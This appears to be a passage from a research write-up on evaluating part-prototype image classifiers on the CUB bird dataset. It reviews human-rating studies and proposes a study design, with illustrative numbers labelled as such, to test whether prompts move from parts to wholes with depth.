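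Kim and colleagues therefore prefer a task in which people see four predictions with their explanations and choose the correct one. Species names are hidden, so people can't rely on what they know about birds, and guessing is right 25% of the time. When the model was right, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Tomczyk and colleagues used a similar four-way task in a pilot study with 33 people, who did no better than chance with PDiscoFormer (25.3%) and reached 43.4% with the new method.

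*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, which vary a lot from person to person. The same objection applies to the five-point ratings in the IVPT study.

To test a claim about depth, raters could decide whether an outlined region covers one body part, several parts or the whole bird. They shouldn't know which layer the region comes from, or whether it comes from a trained prompt, a raw cluster or an arbitrary cut. To find out what a prototype responds to, researchers could show raters three of its regions and ask which of four others belongs with them. If each wrong option shares only the colour, only the body part or only the species with the three regions, raters' mistakes would also suggest which of these they thought the regions had in common.

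### A study design for a 12-layer model on CUB

The following study would test whether prompts go from parts to wholes with depth. All thresholds and results in it are illustrative.

The study measures only the part-or-whole sense, which is fixed before training. For every pair of annotated body points visible in a photograph, it checks whether both fall in the same foreground region. If 12 points are visible and the regions contain 5, 4, 2 and 1 of them, then 17 of the 66 pairs share a region, or 26%. The study then repeats the count using a region map from another photograph and subtracts the second percentage from the first. If the second is 20%, the score is +6 percentage points. The subtraction removes much of the effect of region size and position, so the score is high only if the regions join the parts of the particular bird in the photograph.

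Each model uses a completely frozen DINOv2-B backbone, has IVPT-style prompts at only one layer (2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12), and classifies from the classification token. The models don't merge prompts or use a consistency loss. Each layer is tested with 7, 10 and 16 foreground prototypes, with 10 random seeds per combination, for a total of 180 models. They train on all the training images because Park and Chung found that VPT's accuracy on these birds dropped by 40.7% with eight images per species on a self-supervised backbone.

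As a control, another 60 models, with 10 prototypes each, train on shuffled species labels. The part-shaping losses don't use labels, so these models show which regions those losses produce without the species classification task. Two other controls, clusters of raw patch tokens and prototypes made from random patch tokens, need no network training. Wang and colleagues report two hours of training per model on four GPUs, so the 240 models would take about 20 days on the same hardware.

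The unit of analysis is the seed. CUB's 5,794 test images aren't independent evidence about training, because the regions in all of them come from the same trained prototypes. Each seed gives one slope, from a straight line fitted across the six layers to scores averaged over the three prototype counts. The trend test is a 95% confidence interval for the mean of the 10 slopes. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.56 points per layer, the interval extends about 0.4 points per layer either side of the mean.

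**Decision rule.** The smallest slope that counts as a trend is 1 point per layer, or 10 points from layer 2 to layer 12. A line can hide a single jump, so the average score must also rise both from layer 2 to layer 6 and from layer 6 to layer 12. Possible results might look like this:

| Quantity | Mean slope, in points per layer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompts | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
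| Shuffled labels | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| Raw clusters | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| Trained prompts minus raw clusters | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

With these numbers, the regions behind the prompts go from parts to wholes, because the interval for trained prompts is entirely above 1. But the last interval is entirely below 1, which refutes the claim that training the prompts adds a meaningful trend to the one already in the backbone. If the interval for trained prompts were below 1, even the descriptive claim would fail. An interval below −1 would mean that prompts get finer with depth, and one that included 1 would mean that the test needs more seeds.

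A causal test uses ten further models with prompts at all six layers and 10 prototypes at each. Probes on the final patch tokens learn to locate named body parts and the box around the whole bird. The researchers then replace the prompts with their average value at layers 2 and 4, and separately at layers 10 and 12. If the claim is right, the results should show a double dissociation, with more errors on body parts after the shallow change and more errors on the whole bird after the deep one. If the regions show a trend but the errors don't, the model may contain concepts of different sizes without using them in that order.
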